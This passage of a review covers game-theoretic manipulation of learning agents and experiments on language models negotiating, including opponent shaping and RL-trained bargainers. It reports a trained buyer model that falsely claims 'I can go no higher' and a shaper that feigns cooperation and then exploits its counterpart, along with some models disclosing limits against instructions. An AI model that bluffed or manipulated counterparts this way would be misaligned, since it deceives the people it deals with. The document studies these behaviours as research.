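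The learner's regret is zero, because it earned 0 in total and no single action played in every round would have earned more. But it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle every time it played Right.

Swap regret is a stricter standard that counts this kind of mistake. It compares what the learner earned with what it could have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, choosing the replacement separately for each action. A no-swap-regret learner keeps this gap small. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't average more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner over a long match.

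We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to a best response to the optimiser's average play, or the learner would have gained by swapping it for another. The optimiser's average payoff in the group is therefore about what it would get by committing to that average play as a mixed strategy, and no commitment yields more than the Stackelberg value.

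Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, showed that a learner needs low swap regret to limit an optimiser to its Stackelberg value. If an algorithm can end up with swap regret R, they can construct a game in which an optimiser earns R/2 more in total than its Stackelberg value would give it.

The protection may take a long time to arrive, because the optimiser's average payoff can approach the Stackelberg value very slowly, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). The protection also requires a stronger form of learning if the learner has private information, such as a buyer's value for a good. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value isn't enough. They prove that another method works, but its running time depends on the number of ways to assign an action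 to each value, which is already 59,049 with three actions and ten values.

None of this helps the swerving driver. Deng and colleagues prove that with only two actions, every no-regret learner is also a no-swap-regret learner, so the cap applies in chicken, but it is 3.5, which is what Bully gets. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes no-swap-regret learners as not manipulable, meaning that no strategy gives the optimiser a lasting gain over its Stackelberg value. Over a long match in chicken, such a learner is still as exploitable as a driver who always swerves.

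Simple pressure also takes much less computation to plan than clever manipulation. A computer can quickly find the best commitment when it knows both players' payoffs, but *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that finding the best whole sequence of moves against a given learner is computationally hard. A designer concerned about exploitation should therefore probably worry first about counterparts that simply refuse to concede.

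### Several learners and unknown payoffs

*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that the Stackelberg guarantee, which holds against one learner, can fail against two. In one example, two learners do well whenever their choices match. The optimiser receives 1 if they settle on one matching pair and 0 if they settle on the other. Both pairs leave the learners without regret, and the optimiser has only one action, so it can't move them from the pair that gives it 0 to the pair that gives it 1.

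In a second example, the learners cycle through three pairs of actions. The optimiser's payoffs are 0, 0 and −1, so it averages −1/3, although every Nash equilibrium between the learners would give it 0. The learners' moves form a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no player gains by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it occurs. D'Andrea proves that an optimiser can still get a weaker payoff guarantee against learners that meet a condition close to no swap regret, by choosing the commitment that gives it the highest payoff in the worst correlated equilibrium.

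The guarantee also assumes that the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs, since it must know what the learner will find worth conceding. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove that without this knowledge no method works against every no-regret learner. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the optimiser uses, some no-regret learner will keep the optimiser's payoff well below its Stackelberg value in one of the two games.

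In chicken, for example, suppose the optimiser doesn't know whether the learner values a crash at 1, as in the usual table, or at 2. If the value is 2, the learner prefers going straight whatever the optimiser does, so the optimiser should swerve and accept 1.5. The optimiser tests the learner by going straight for the first 200 of 10,000 rounds. A learner that values a crash at 1 can go straight throughout the test and get 100 less in total than it would by swerving. If the optimiser then gives up and swerves for the remaining 9,800 rounds, the learner gets 3.5 in each of them and has no regret.

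Lengthening the test doesn't solve the problem. If it takes up a fixed share of the match, the optimiser loses too much against a learner that really does prefer the crash, but if it takes up a vanishing share, a learner can hold out until it ends at little loss. The learner's best defence is therefore to behave like a player who never concedes, as flexible bargainers do in Abreu and Gul's model.

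A designer would have to build this defence in deliberately. Ordinary learning algorithms reveal their payoffs by which way they adjust, and Zhang and colleagues show that an optimiser can use this if it knows something about the update rule. Suppose a two-action learner always shifts toward the action that would have done better against the optimiser's last mixture. The optimiser can try a mixture, see which way the learner moves, and halve the range in which the learner's point of indifference must lie. After ten steps, it can locate that point to within a thousandth. It can then commit to its best strategy, with a small margin for error.

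How quickly the learner forgets also matters. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites results showing that an optimiser may need exponentially long to approach its Stackelberg value against mean-based learners with long memories. It also cites proofs that approaching that value can be impossible if the learner is strategic or its responses are noisy. Slow or erratic learning therefore offers some protection against a counterpart that is still finding out what the learner wants, but less against one that already knows and has time to wait.

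### Misreporting to one's own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that people who send a learning agent to bargain for them can often do better by lying to it about their preferences.

In their model, each user enters some private information, such as a production cost, into a no-regret learning agent. The agents then play each other many times. Each agent tries to maximise its user's payoff according to what the user entered, and none tries to reward or punish another. A user who understands how the agents learn can enter false information that makes their own agent more aggressive, so that the other agent learns to back off.

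One of their examples is a market much like the one in Dürsch and colleagues' experiment. Two firms choose quantities, the price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report their true costs, the agents settle on a quantity of 1/6 each, and each firm earns 1/36, or about 0.028.

Now suppose the first firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8. Its agent produces 1/4, and the other agent learns to cut back to 1/8. At its true cost, the first firm earns 1/32, or about 0.031, while the honest firm's profit falls to 1/64. The first firm would also choose to produce 1/4 if it could commit before the other moved, so the false report works like one of Schelling's binding promises. The agent maximizes profit for the false cost, so it keeps producing more than would be the firm's best reply to the other's output at its true cost.

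The second firm can lie as well. When each firm's report is the best reply to the other's, both claim a cost of 2/5. The agents then produce 1/5 each, and each firm earns only 1/50, less than if both had told the truth. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, however, both users misreport and do better than they would with honest reports, because the lies lead the agents to an outcome close to cooperation.

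Their results do not cover chicken, but the same reasoning applies. A user can tell the agent that a crash is worth 2 instead of 1. Going straight then has a higher reported payoff than swerving whatever the other driver does, so the agent turns into Bully. If the other user has been honest, that user's agent learns to swerve. The table shows the users' true average payoffs over a long match, assuming that the agents of two honest users are equally likely to settle on either unequal equilibrium.

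| | B's user is honest | B's user misreports |
|---|---|---|
| **A's user is honest** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **A's user misreports** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each user wants to misreport if the other is honest and to report honestly if the other misreports, so the choice of what to report is itself a game of chicken. A user who could report first and prove to the other what they had reported would win.

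## Agents trained to influence their counterpart

In Kolumbus and Nisan's work, users make an agent stubborn by lying to it, then rely on the other agent to adapt. A developer can instead train an agent to choose its behaviour partly for its effect on what its counterpart learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Bully shapes its opponent in chicken without training, because its designers knew that a Q-learner would end up swerving. A trained shaping agent has to find the tactic itself, and may find a different one in other games.

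### Including the counterpart's next update

Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in 2018. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) describes it for two agents whose policies are sets of adjustable numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, and whose expected payoffs are V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

A naive learner changes its own numbers in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, with the other's numbers held fixed. For agent 1 this direction is the gradient ∇₁V₁. A LOLA learner follows the gradient of a different quantity:

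V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

Here ∇₂V₂ is the direction in which agent 2 would move to raise its own payoff, and η is the learning rate that agent 1 assumes for agent 2. The second argument is therefore agent 2's policy after its next update. That update depends on θ₁, so agent 1 can influence it by changing its own behaviour.

When η is small, the LOLA gradient is roughly the sum of three terms. The last column of the table gives these terms for chicken with Littman and Stone's payoffs. If agent 1 swerves with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, agent 1's payoff is 1 + 0.5p + 2.5q − pq.

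| Term | General form | In chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | ∇₁V₁ | 0.5 − q |
| **Anticipate** | η(∇₂V₂)(∇₂∇₁V₁) | −η(0.5 − p) |
| **Shape** | η(∇₂V₁)(∇₁∇₂V₂) | −η(2.5 − p) |

The naive term makes agent 1 swerve more if agent 2 swerves less than half the time. The anticipate term corrects this for the move agent 2 is about to make. The shape term is agent 1's gain from agent 2 swerving more, 2.5 − p, times the effect of agent 1's swerving on agent 2's update. That effect is negative, because the more agent 1 swerves, the less reason agent 2 has to swerve. The shape term therefore always pushes agent 1 toward going straight.

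Suppose both drivers start at the mixed equilibrium, each swerving half the time. Two naive learners would stay there. Suppose instead that agent 1 uses LOLA with η = 0.1, and both agents move by a tenth of their gradients at each update. Agent 1's first two terms are zero but its shape term is −0.2, so it lowers its probability of swerving to 0.48. Agent 2, still a naive learner, then does slightly better by swerving more. After ten updates, agent 1 swerves 25 per cent of the time and agent 2 swerves 60 per cent of the time. After twenty, agent 1 never swerves and agent 2 always does.

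Shaping can also make an agent harder to exploit. In one of Hutter's examples, a proposer with $10 can offer an even split or keep $8 and offer $2, and the responder can refuse the $2, which leaves both with nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept more often, because $2 is better than nothing. But the proposer earns more from the even split if the responder accepts the $2 less than five eighths of the time. A LOLA responder with a high enough η takes this into account, and from some starting points it learns to refuse more often.

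### When both agents shape

Hutter tested LOLA in a game of chicken that pays each driver 30 if both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. The agents could predict each other's choices, so each could learn either to react to the predicted move or to ignore it. Every agent had an actual learning rate of 1, and each pair made 1,000 updates.

When two naive learners played each other, one always ended up swerving and the other going straight, for an average payoff of 20. Small differences in their starting policies determined which one swerved. When two LOLA learners played each other, the result depended on the learning rate each assumed for the other. The table shows each row agent's average payoff against each column agent over 100 runs.

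| Assumed rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 22.50 | 9.80 | 39.99 | 39.60 |
| **3** | 33.00 | 21.17 | 39.39 | 38.80 |
| **10** | 0.00 | 1.00 | 19.94 | 9.83 |
| **30** | 0.40 | 1.20 | 29.43 | 19.66 |

An agent that assumed a rate of 3 beat one that assumed 1, by 33.00 to 9.80. But an agent that assumed 10 lost to both and yielded almost every time. Hutter attributes this to the agent extending its opponent's current direction of change too far, which makes its forecast unreliable. Among these agents, 3 was a developer's best choice or close to it, whatever the other developer picked.

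If both developers pick 3, each agent averages about 21, slightly more than two naive learners get but well below the 30 from mutual swerving. In the prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners with the same setting got 29.8 out of a possible 30 for mutual cooperation. Shaping helps there because each agent tries to lead the other toward cooperation, whereas in chicken the two agents push toward different equilibria. However, Hutter found more mutual swerving when the agents played chicken repeatedly and could respond to past moves.

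Two shapers can also do much worse than two naive learners. When Hutter used the three-term approximation with high assumed rates, both agents learned to go straight and crashed. The simplified example above shows how. If neither driver ever swerves, each one's naive term is 0.5, which favours swerving, but the other two terms add up to −3η. Once η is above 1/6, the total is negative and both keep going straight. Each agent's update relies on the forecast that the other will begin to yield, as a naive learner would, but the other is also a shaper and doesn't yield.

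Letcher and colleagues had designed a variant called SOS (stable opponent shaping) to prevent this kind of mutual overconfidence. It weakens the shape term when that term conflicts with the other two. With the approximation and high assumed rates, SOS learners still crashed. SOS did prevent the problem in another game, where two SOS learners earned more than two LOLA learners. But a LOLA learner could exploit an SOS learner in that game, so each developer had a reason to choose LOLA whatever the other chose.

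### Shaping a language model

LOLA needs the counterpart's payoffs and learning rule, and it accounts for only the counterpart's next update. It also requires second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a language model. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) avoided these calculations by training the shaper against a counterpart that learns during the match. They rewarded the shaper for its total payoff over several of the counterpart's updates.

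Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. They learned through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. A prompt gave the payoffs and the last round's moves, and the model answered with a single letter for its move. Each episode lasted 20 rounds, and each trial consisted of five consecutive episodes. The naive learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only after each trial. The shaper's prompt also showed how many times each outcome had occurred in the trial so far.

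In their version of chicken, each driver gets 2 if both swerve and loses 5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Going straight has a higher expected payoff than swerving only if the other driver swerves more than six times in seven. The table shows average payoffs per round after training, with the prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing shaper |
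|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |

In each of ten training runs in chicken, one naive learner learned to go straight and the other to swerve. They were equally likely to end up in either role, so their averages of 2.00 don't mean that both swerved. The shaper got the better role every time. It stopped swerving early in training, and the naive learner then settled into yielding.

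The result held up in several further tests. Garcia Segura and colleagues varied how often the counterpart swerved at the start by changing the letters that stood for its moves. The shaper averaged 3.00, 2.99 and 2.95 against counterparts that began by swerving about 75, 50 and 25 per cent of the time. It did equally well in games of 50 and 100 rounds and when the prompt gave the payoffs as a table. But when the prompt listed the moves in reverse order, both models began by swerving almost every time. The researchers had to add a reward for trying both moves, and even then, in one of five runs, the shaper never learned that going straight had the higher payoff.

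The researchers also tested whether the shaper won only because it saw more information. They gave an ordinary learner a count of past outcomes in the current episode, and at first it won 80 per cent of its runs. After they changed the letters that stood for the other player's moves, it lost every run. The extra information wasn't enough to ensure a win, and which ordinary learner yielded seems to have depended on their starting habits.

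These tests don't rule out a simpler explanation for the chicken result. The researchers set the shaper's learning rate to at most a tenth of its counterpart's, mainly to keep training stable. Littman and Stone's work suggests that the slower learner tends to win in chicken anyway. A program that never swerved might also have scored close to 3, but the reported comparisons don't include one.

The prisoner's dilemma is better evidence of shaping. A player who always defects is guaranteed a payoff of at least 1 per round, but the naive learner ended up with only 0.10. The shaper kept cooperating just often enough during training for its counterpart to learn to cooperate, then gradually withdrew its own cooperation. If the shaper had simply defected throughout, its counterpart would have learned to defect too.

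Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in games with two moves and no conversation, and never paired two shapers. The attack works only if the counterpart's developer keeps training it on its own encounters. If a model's weights stay fixed, an opponent can exploit its habits but can't use this attack to teach it new ones.

### Learning to bargain over a price

Most work on training language models to negotiate keeps the counterpart's weights fixed. The trained model then learns how a particular seller or buyer concedes, much as an informed buyer learns a concession schedule. Unlike that buyer, the model can also use arguments.

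Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 as a buyer. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and software blocked any sale below the seller's cost. They bargained over 802 products with real descriptions and list prices, and each side had a private price limit.

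The buyer's reward for a deal was its budget minus the price, divided by the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 would earn the buyer 15/20, or 0.75. The buyer earned 0 if there was no deal, and an offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1.

Liu and colleagues divide the 60 training iterations into four phases. The untrained model's opening offers were close to its full budget. In the first 12 iterations it learned to open much lower, which brought better prices. From iteration 12 to 20 it opened so low that the seller often walked away. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising because the failed negotiations offset the gains from a few very good deals.

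Between iterations 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the agreement rate recovered. From iteration 30 on, it lowered them again, but this time about 90 per cent of negotiations still ended in a deal. Conversations also grew longer, as the buyer spent more turns arguing for a lower price.

One test product had a list price of $70, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50, received a counter-offer of $60 and went straight to $56. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, told the seller "I can go no higher", and bought at $30. This was a bluff, since it still had $26 to spend. Through training, a flexible bargainer had learned to imitate an obstinate one without being shown examples.

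On 128 products kept out of training, the trained buyer reached a deal in 92 per cent of negotiations and captured 84 per cent of the available surplus in those deals. Before training, the figures were 73 and 24 per cent. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, closed as many deals but captured only 44 per cent of the surplus. Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. The buyer might also have learned how low this particular seller would go and how many refusals that took, and the price results can't show which explanation is correct.

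### Losing the willingness to walk away

Training can also make a negotiator easier to pressure. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then underwent reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1.

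Imitation made the models bargain harder. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the 14-billion-parameter model had closed 97 per cent of the negotiations in which a profitable deal was possible. After imitation it closed only 49 per cent, but on much better terms. Reinforcement learning then raised the closing rate to 99 per cent and lowered the model's share of the surplus to 40 per cent, about what it had been before imitation.

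Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. The model earned its share of the surplus for a deal and nothing for walking away, even when walking away was right. A deal at a loss also earned nothing, so this part of the reward did not favour walking away over a losing deal. The effect was clearest in the smaller model. When no price could suit both sides, it sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 4 per cent of negotiations before training, 0.5 per cent after imitation and 4 per cent again after reinforcement learning. The larger model almost never did so at any stage.

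Giving way more often raised the larger seller's average share of the surplus. After imitation, it closed half its deals. The highest share that Bergemann and colleagues report for sellers in any price range is 68 per cent. Even if the larger seller had captured that much in the deals it closed, it would have got only about 34 per cent overall. After reinforcement learning, it got about 40 per cent.

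This doesn't explain the smaller model's results as a buyer. Its share of the surplus fell from 41 to 20 per cent during reinforcement learning, and it closed no more deals than before, so the reward for surplus must have fallen too. Other parts of the reward may have contributed. One was a penalty for accepting worse terms than the model had earlier refused, which it could avoid by accepting early.

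Liu and colleagues also gave no reward for walking away, yet their buyer became tougher. Unlike the other study, theirs penalised offers above the budget, and the share of test negotiations with such offers fell from about 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But the two studies also used different models, opponents and earlier training, so the penalty may not be the reason their buyer became tougher.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried more directly to teach a model when to concede and when to push back. Their method, SocialRL, trains a 4-billion-parameter model in six settings, including price haggling, job interviews and scheduling. After training, 78 per cent of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3 per cent. An opening below the target leaves the buyer room to concede and still get the price it wants.

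In one version of the training, the model also learned to write down what it thought the other side wanted, choose a move, and then predict the reply. Hua and colleagues found that only the accuracy of the predicted reply was associated with better results. A negotiator can know that a seller cares mostly about price but not whether another refusal will bring a concession or end the talks.

### Skill against unfamiliar counterparts

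Liu and colleagues also tested their trained buyer against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not trained against. The buyer reached a deal in 75 per cent of negotiations and still did better than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer. It is unclear how much surplus it captured, because the paper gives 0.408 both as its average reward and as its share of the surplus in completed deals. The two can't be equal when a quarter of negotiations fail and earn nothing. On either reading, the buyer did much worse than it did against the seller it had trained with.

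The buyer's advantage also shrank when the researchers told the original seller to behave differently. The buyer captured 70 per cent of the surplus from a seller told to beg for a higher price, 50 per cent from one told to insult the buyer, and only 13 per cent from one told to refuse nearly every offer. The last figure was still far higher than other models managed, but the drop suggests that most of the buyer's success depended on the seller being ready to concede.

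Hua and colleagues found that training carried over between settings with a similar structure. Training in a broad negotiation over several issues helped in nearly all the other settings, but training in a setting unlike the rest did not help in any other. So a model trained to haggle over a used bicycle may learn little about dividing up tasks.

The same kind of negotiation can go badly in a different market. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in a simulated freight market between nine kinds of negotiating software, including fixed rules, search, imitation and reinforcement learning. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at once, for up to 12 turns. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers from among the agreed deals. Each shipper preferred the cheapest carrier, and each carrier preferred the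 shipper who paid most.

The matching changes what a tough carrier can gain. A carrier that holds out for $2,100 may get the shipper to agree and still lose the load to a rival that settled for $2,050.

One carrier learned to negotiate by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations. In a market with nine carriers and nine shippers, it tied for first place with two others. With seven carriers and nine shippers, it earned more than every other carrier. But with nine carriers and seven shippers, the share of rounds in which it won a load fell from 62 to 16 per cent. The average carrier would have won a load in 78 per cent of rounds if every shipper had found a carrier. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute the drop to competition from other carriers, which it had never faced in training.

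A second reinforcement learner, trained against rivals, found a partner more than 91 per cent of the time in every market. But as a shipper, it earned less than all eight competitors in two of the three markets. The researchers traced its low earnings to a software mismatch that gave some of its inputs different values in the tournament than in training, so those earnings are weak evidence about whether training against rivals works.

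Nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters took part in a separate round. They lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest other programs by a statistically significant margin and won none. This was partly because they were slow. One model found a partner only 2.5 per cent of the time because its answers, generated on the researchers' single graphics processor, took longer than the 90-second limit.

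None of the nine original programs kept learning during the tournament. A carrier that did might have lowered its price once it stopped winning loads, but its rivals could then have influenced what it learned.

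## How language models concede

Companies have begun to let language models negotiate for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Walmart, which uses agents from the firm Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Researchers have therefore tested how general-purpose models bargain with only a prompt to guide them and no special training in bargaining. Many of these models concede in regular ways.

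A model can concede in a regular pattern that a counterpart can't exploit. Suppose two players simultaneously demand shares of a surplus of 1, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 1. A model that always demands 0.4 is exploitable, because a counterpart that knows this can demand 0.6. A model that demands 0.3 half the time and 0.5 the other half also demands 0.4 on average, but a counterpart that demands 0.7 gets it only half the time, for an average of 0.35. The counterpart does better by demanding 0.5, which it always gets, so knowing the pattern gains it nothing over an equal split.

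To measure how exploitable a model is, a researcher has to pair it with a counterpart that knows or learns its pattern of conceding, and measure how much the counterpart gains. Most experiments so far have recorded only the pattern.

### Generous offers in a trading game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people and language models in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar a chip. Players take turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, and each makes three proposals. The other two players accept or refuse each proposal, and if both accept, one of them is picked at random to trade.

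The researchers recruited 216 people, who played in groups of three for real money. They then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in May 2024. Other groups consisted of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each set of values the others might have and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain to itself. It assumes the others will accept anything that leaves them better off, and it discards values that don't fit what they accept or refuse.

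In the three-colour version, the GPT-4o groups captured 62 per cent of the maximum total gain, and the human groups captured 59 per cent. Across all versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42 to 45 per cent and the Bayesian agents 74 to 80 per cent.

GPT-4o and the human players reached similar totals with very different offers. People mostly proposed swapping roughly equal numbers of chips. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have earned them little or lost them money. Other copies of the model accepted most of these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often refused.

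A group's total gain doesn't measure how much such generosity costs the player who makes the offer. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to the first player and 90 cents to the second, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the first player trades one blue chip for one green, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40. If the first player gives two blue chips for one green, the first gains only 10 cents and the second gains $1.30. The total doubles because more blue chips go to the player who values them more. At three for one, the total rises to $2.10, but the first player loses 10 cents.

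In a group of identical models, each player gives money away but also receives money from the others. A Bayesian agent in the same group could accept the generous offers and make none in return. Qian and colleagues warn that more demanding counterparts could exploit the models' generosity, and that people who recognise it may start to bargain harder. These predictions are untested, because the researchers never mixed people, models and Bayesian agents in one group.

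The habit hurt GPT-4o even when no opponent exploited it. The model often committed its chips to an early trade and then lacked the chips for a better one. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

### Small models and a house sale

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, looked for patterns in the size and timing of concessions in negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer will pay up to $235,000, and the seller will accept as little as $225,000. The researchers compared records of human negotiations with 100 negotiations for each of four OpenAI models, which played both sides: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. These are small models, and OpenAI has since released newer generations.

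They fitted each side's offers to the curve

offer = d + b tanh(ax − c),

where x is the round. The curve is S-shaped, so it can describe an agent that hardly moves at first, concedes quickly and then hardly moves again. The number d is the centre of the offers, 2|b| is the full distance the agent is willing to move, a sets the speed and c the timing. The fast stretch lasts about 1.32/|a| rounds. In a negotiation of T rounds, the share of time outside that stretch is

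1 − 1.32/(|a|T),

which Shah and colleagues use as an index of rigidity. Human sellers scored 0.72 and human buyers 0.64. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 0.008 as a buyer, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign that it complied too readily.

The prices suggest a different conclusion, because the index measures only when an agent concedes, not how much. GPT-4.1-mini's offers as a buyer centred on $225,000, and its median deal was also $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. The buyer hardly conceded, while the seller gave up the whole $10,000 between their limits. Human pairs typically settled in the middle, at $230,000.

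Some of the models also revealed their lowest acceptable price early when selling, against their instructions. A buyer facing such a seller doesn't need to work out a concession schedule.

Shah and colleagues then changed each side's bargaining power. A strong party had a good alternative to the deal and plenty of time, and a weak party had neither. The table shows median prices in thousands of dollars when the prompt also described the house and recent sales nearby.

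| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong seller** | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| **Weak seller** | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| **Strong buyer** | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| **Weak buyer** | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

With three of the models, a weak seller got exactly as much as a strong one, and with o4-mini the weak seller got more. The wording of the prompt mattered more than bargaining power. When Shah and colleagues left out the description of the house, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in all these cases. Including the description raised the model's price by at least $5,000, although neither side's limit had changed. Differences in power moved the price by less than $4,000.

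These models' bargaining habits depended on the prompt. Because a model played both sides, the experiment also can't show whether a price of $225,000 came from a seller that conceded easily, a buyer that conceded little, or both.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator could avoid needless concessions by learning what its counterpart cares about most and asking for something in return for it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. Two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, had to agree on ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the delivery date, the interior and the warranty. Each side had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. Each side's score ranged from 0, for the worst contract it was allowed to sign, to 1, for its ideal one. The researchers also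 repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| **Buyer only** | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| **Seller only** | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| **Both** | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

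When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069. This gain is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's drop of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller gained.

The seller had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract statements about the other side's priorities from each side's written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70 per cent of an informed buyer's statements about the seller's five main priorities were correct. Informed sellers took longer to mention the buyer's priorities but also did much better than uninformed ones.

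The models failed to ask for anything in return for their concessions. A seller that knows the buyer badly wants a luxury interior, for example, could offer it for another $2,000. For each such concession, Cosentino and colleagues measured whether the same offer also improved the terms that mattered most to the side making it. On average, those terms usually stayed the same or got slightly worse. When only one side had a list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

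When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that conceded on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

The final price was closely related to the first price proposed, but had little to do with how much either side cared about price. A buyer might therefore do well to open low and tell the seller truthfully what else it wants. This is only a guess, because Cosentino and colleagues did not set the opening price themselves, so some other feature of a conversation could have raised both the first price and the last.

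The researchers tried a simple remedy. Before each offer, both models had to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return and a concrete exchange. When both sides were informed, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the agreements were no more efficient. Each exchange made sense by itself, but one side's proposal often interfered with the other's.

This weakness also limits what a language model can gain by exploiting an opponent. Cosentino and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that leading language models keep sophisticated models of their opponents in repeated rock-paper-scissors. In the car negotiations, the seller mostly used similar knowledge to decide what to concede.

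### Which model sells to which

In all of these experiments, each model bargained with a copy of itself. Liang and Xu also paired models from different companies, which makes it possible to tell a soft seller from a stubborn buyer.

In the study's game, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it at 60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, but the seller doesn't. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each side knows both discount factors. The study covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini), Google (Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B). OpenAI and Google have since released newer flagships.

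Unlike the small models in the house sale, these models responded to bargaining power, though less than theory predicts. With a discount factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13 per cent of the surplus, but buyers got 40 per cent. When the buyer was the more patient party, the equilibrium share was 91 per cent, but buyers got 71 per cent. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium does. A party in a weak position would therefore do better in a negotiation between these models than in one between players who follow the equilibrium.

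The division also depended on which company made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 for Google's and 70 for Alibaba's. These differences persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language doesn't fully explain them.

The table combines Liang and Xu's results for the three flagship models. Each cell shows the buyer's percentage of the surplus, averaged over the same mix of discount factors.

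| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 |
| **Gemini-3-Pro buys** | 54.3 | 53.9 | 79.0 |
| **Qwen3-Max buys** | 59.1 | 61.2 | 91.4 |

Qwen3-Max was a weak seller against all three buyers. It tended to respond passively, with offers a little above its cost. Impatience doesn't explain this, since the seller was at least as patient as the buyer in three of the four settings.

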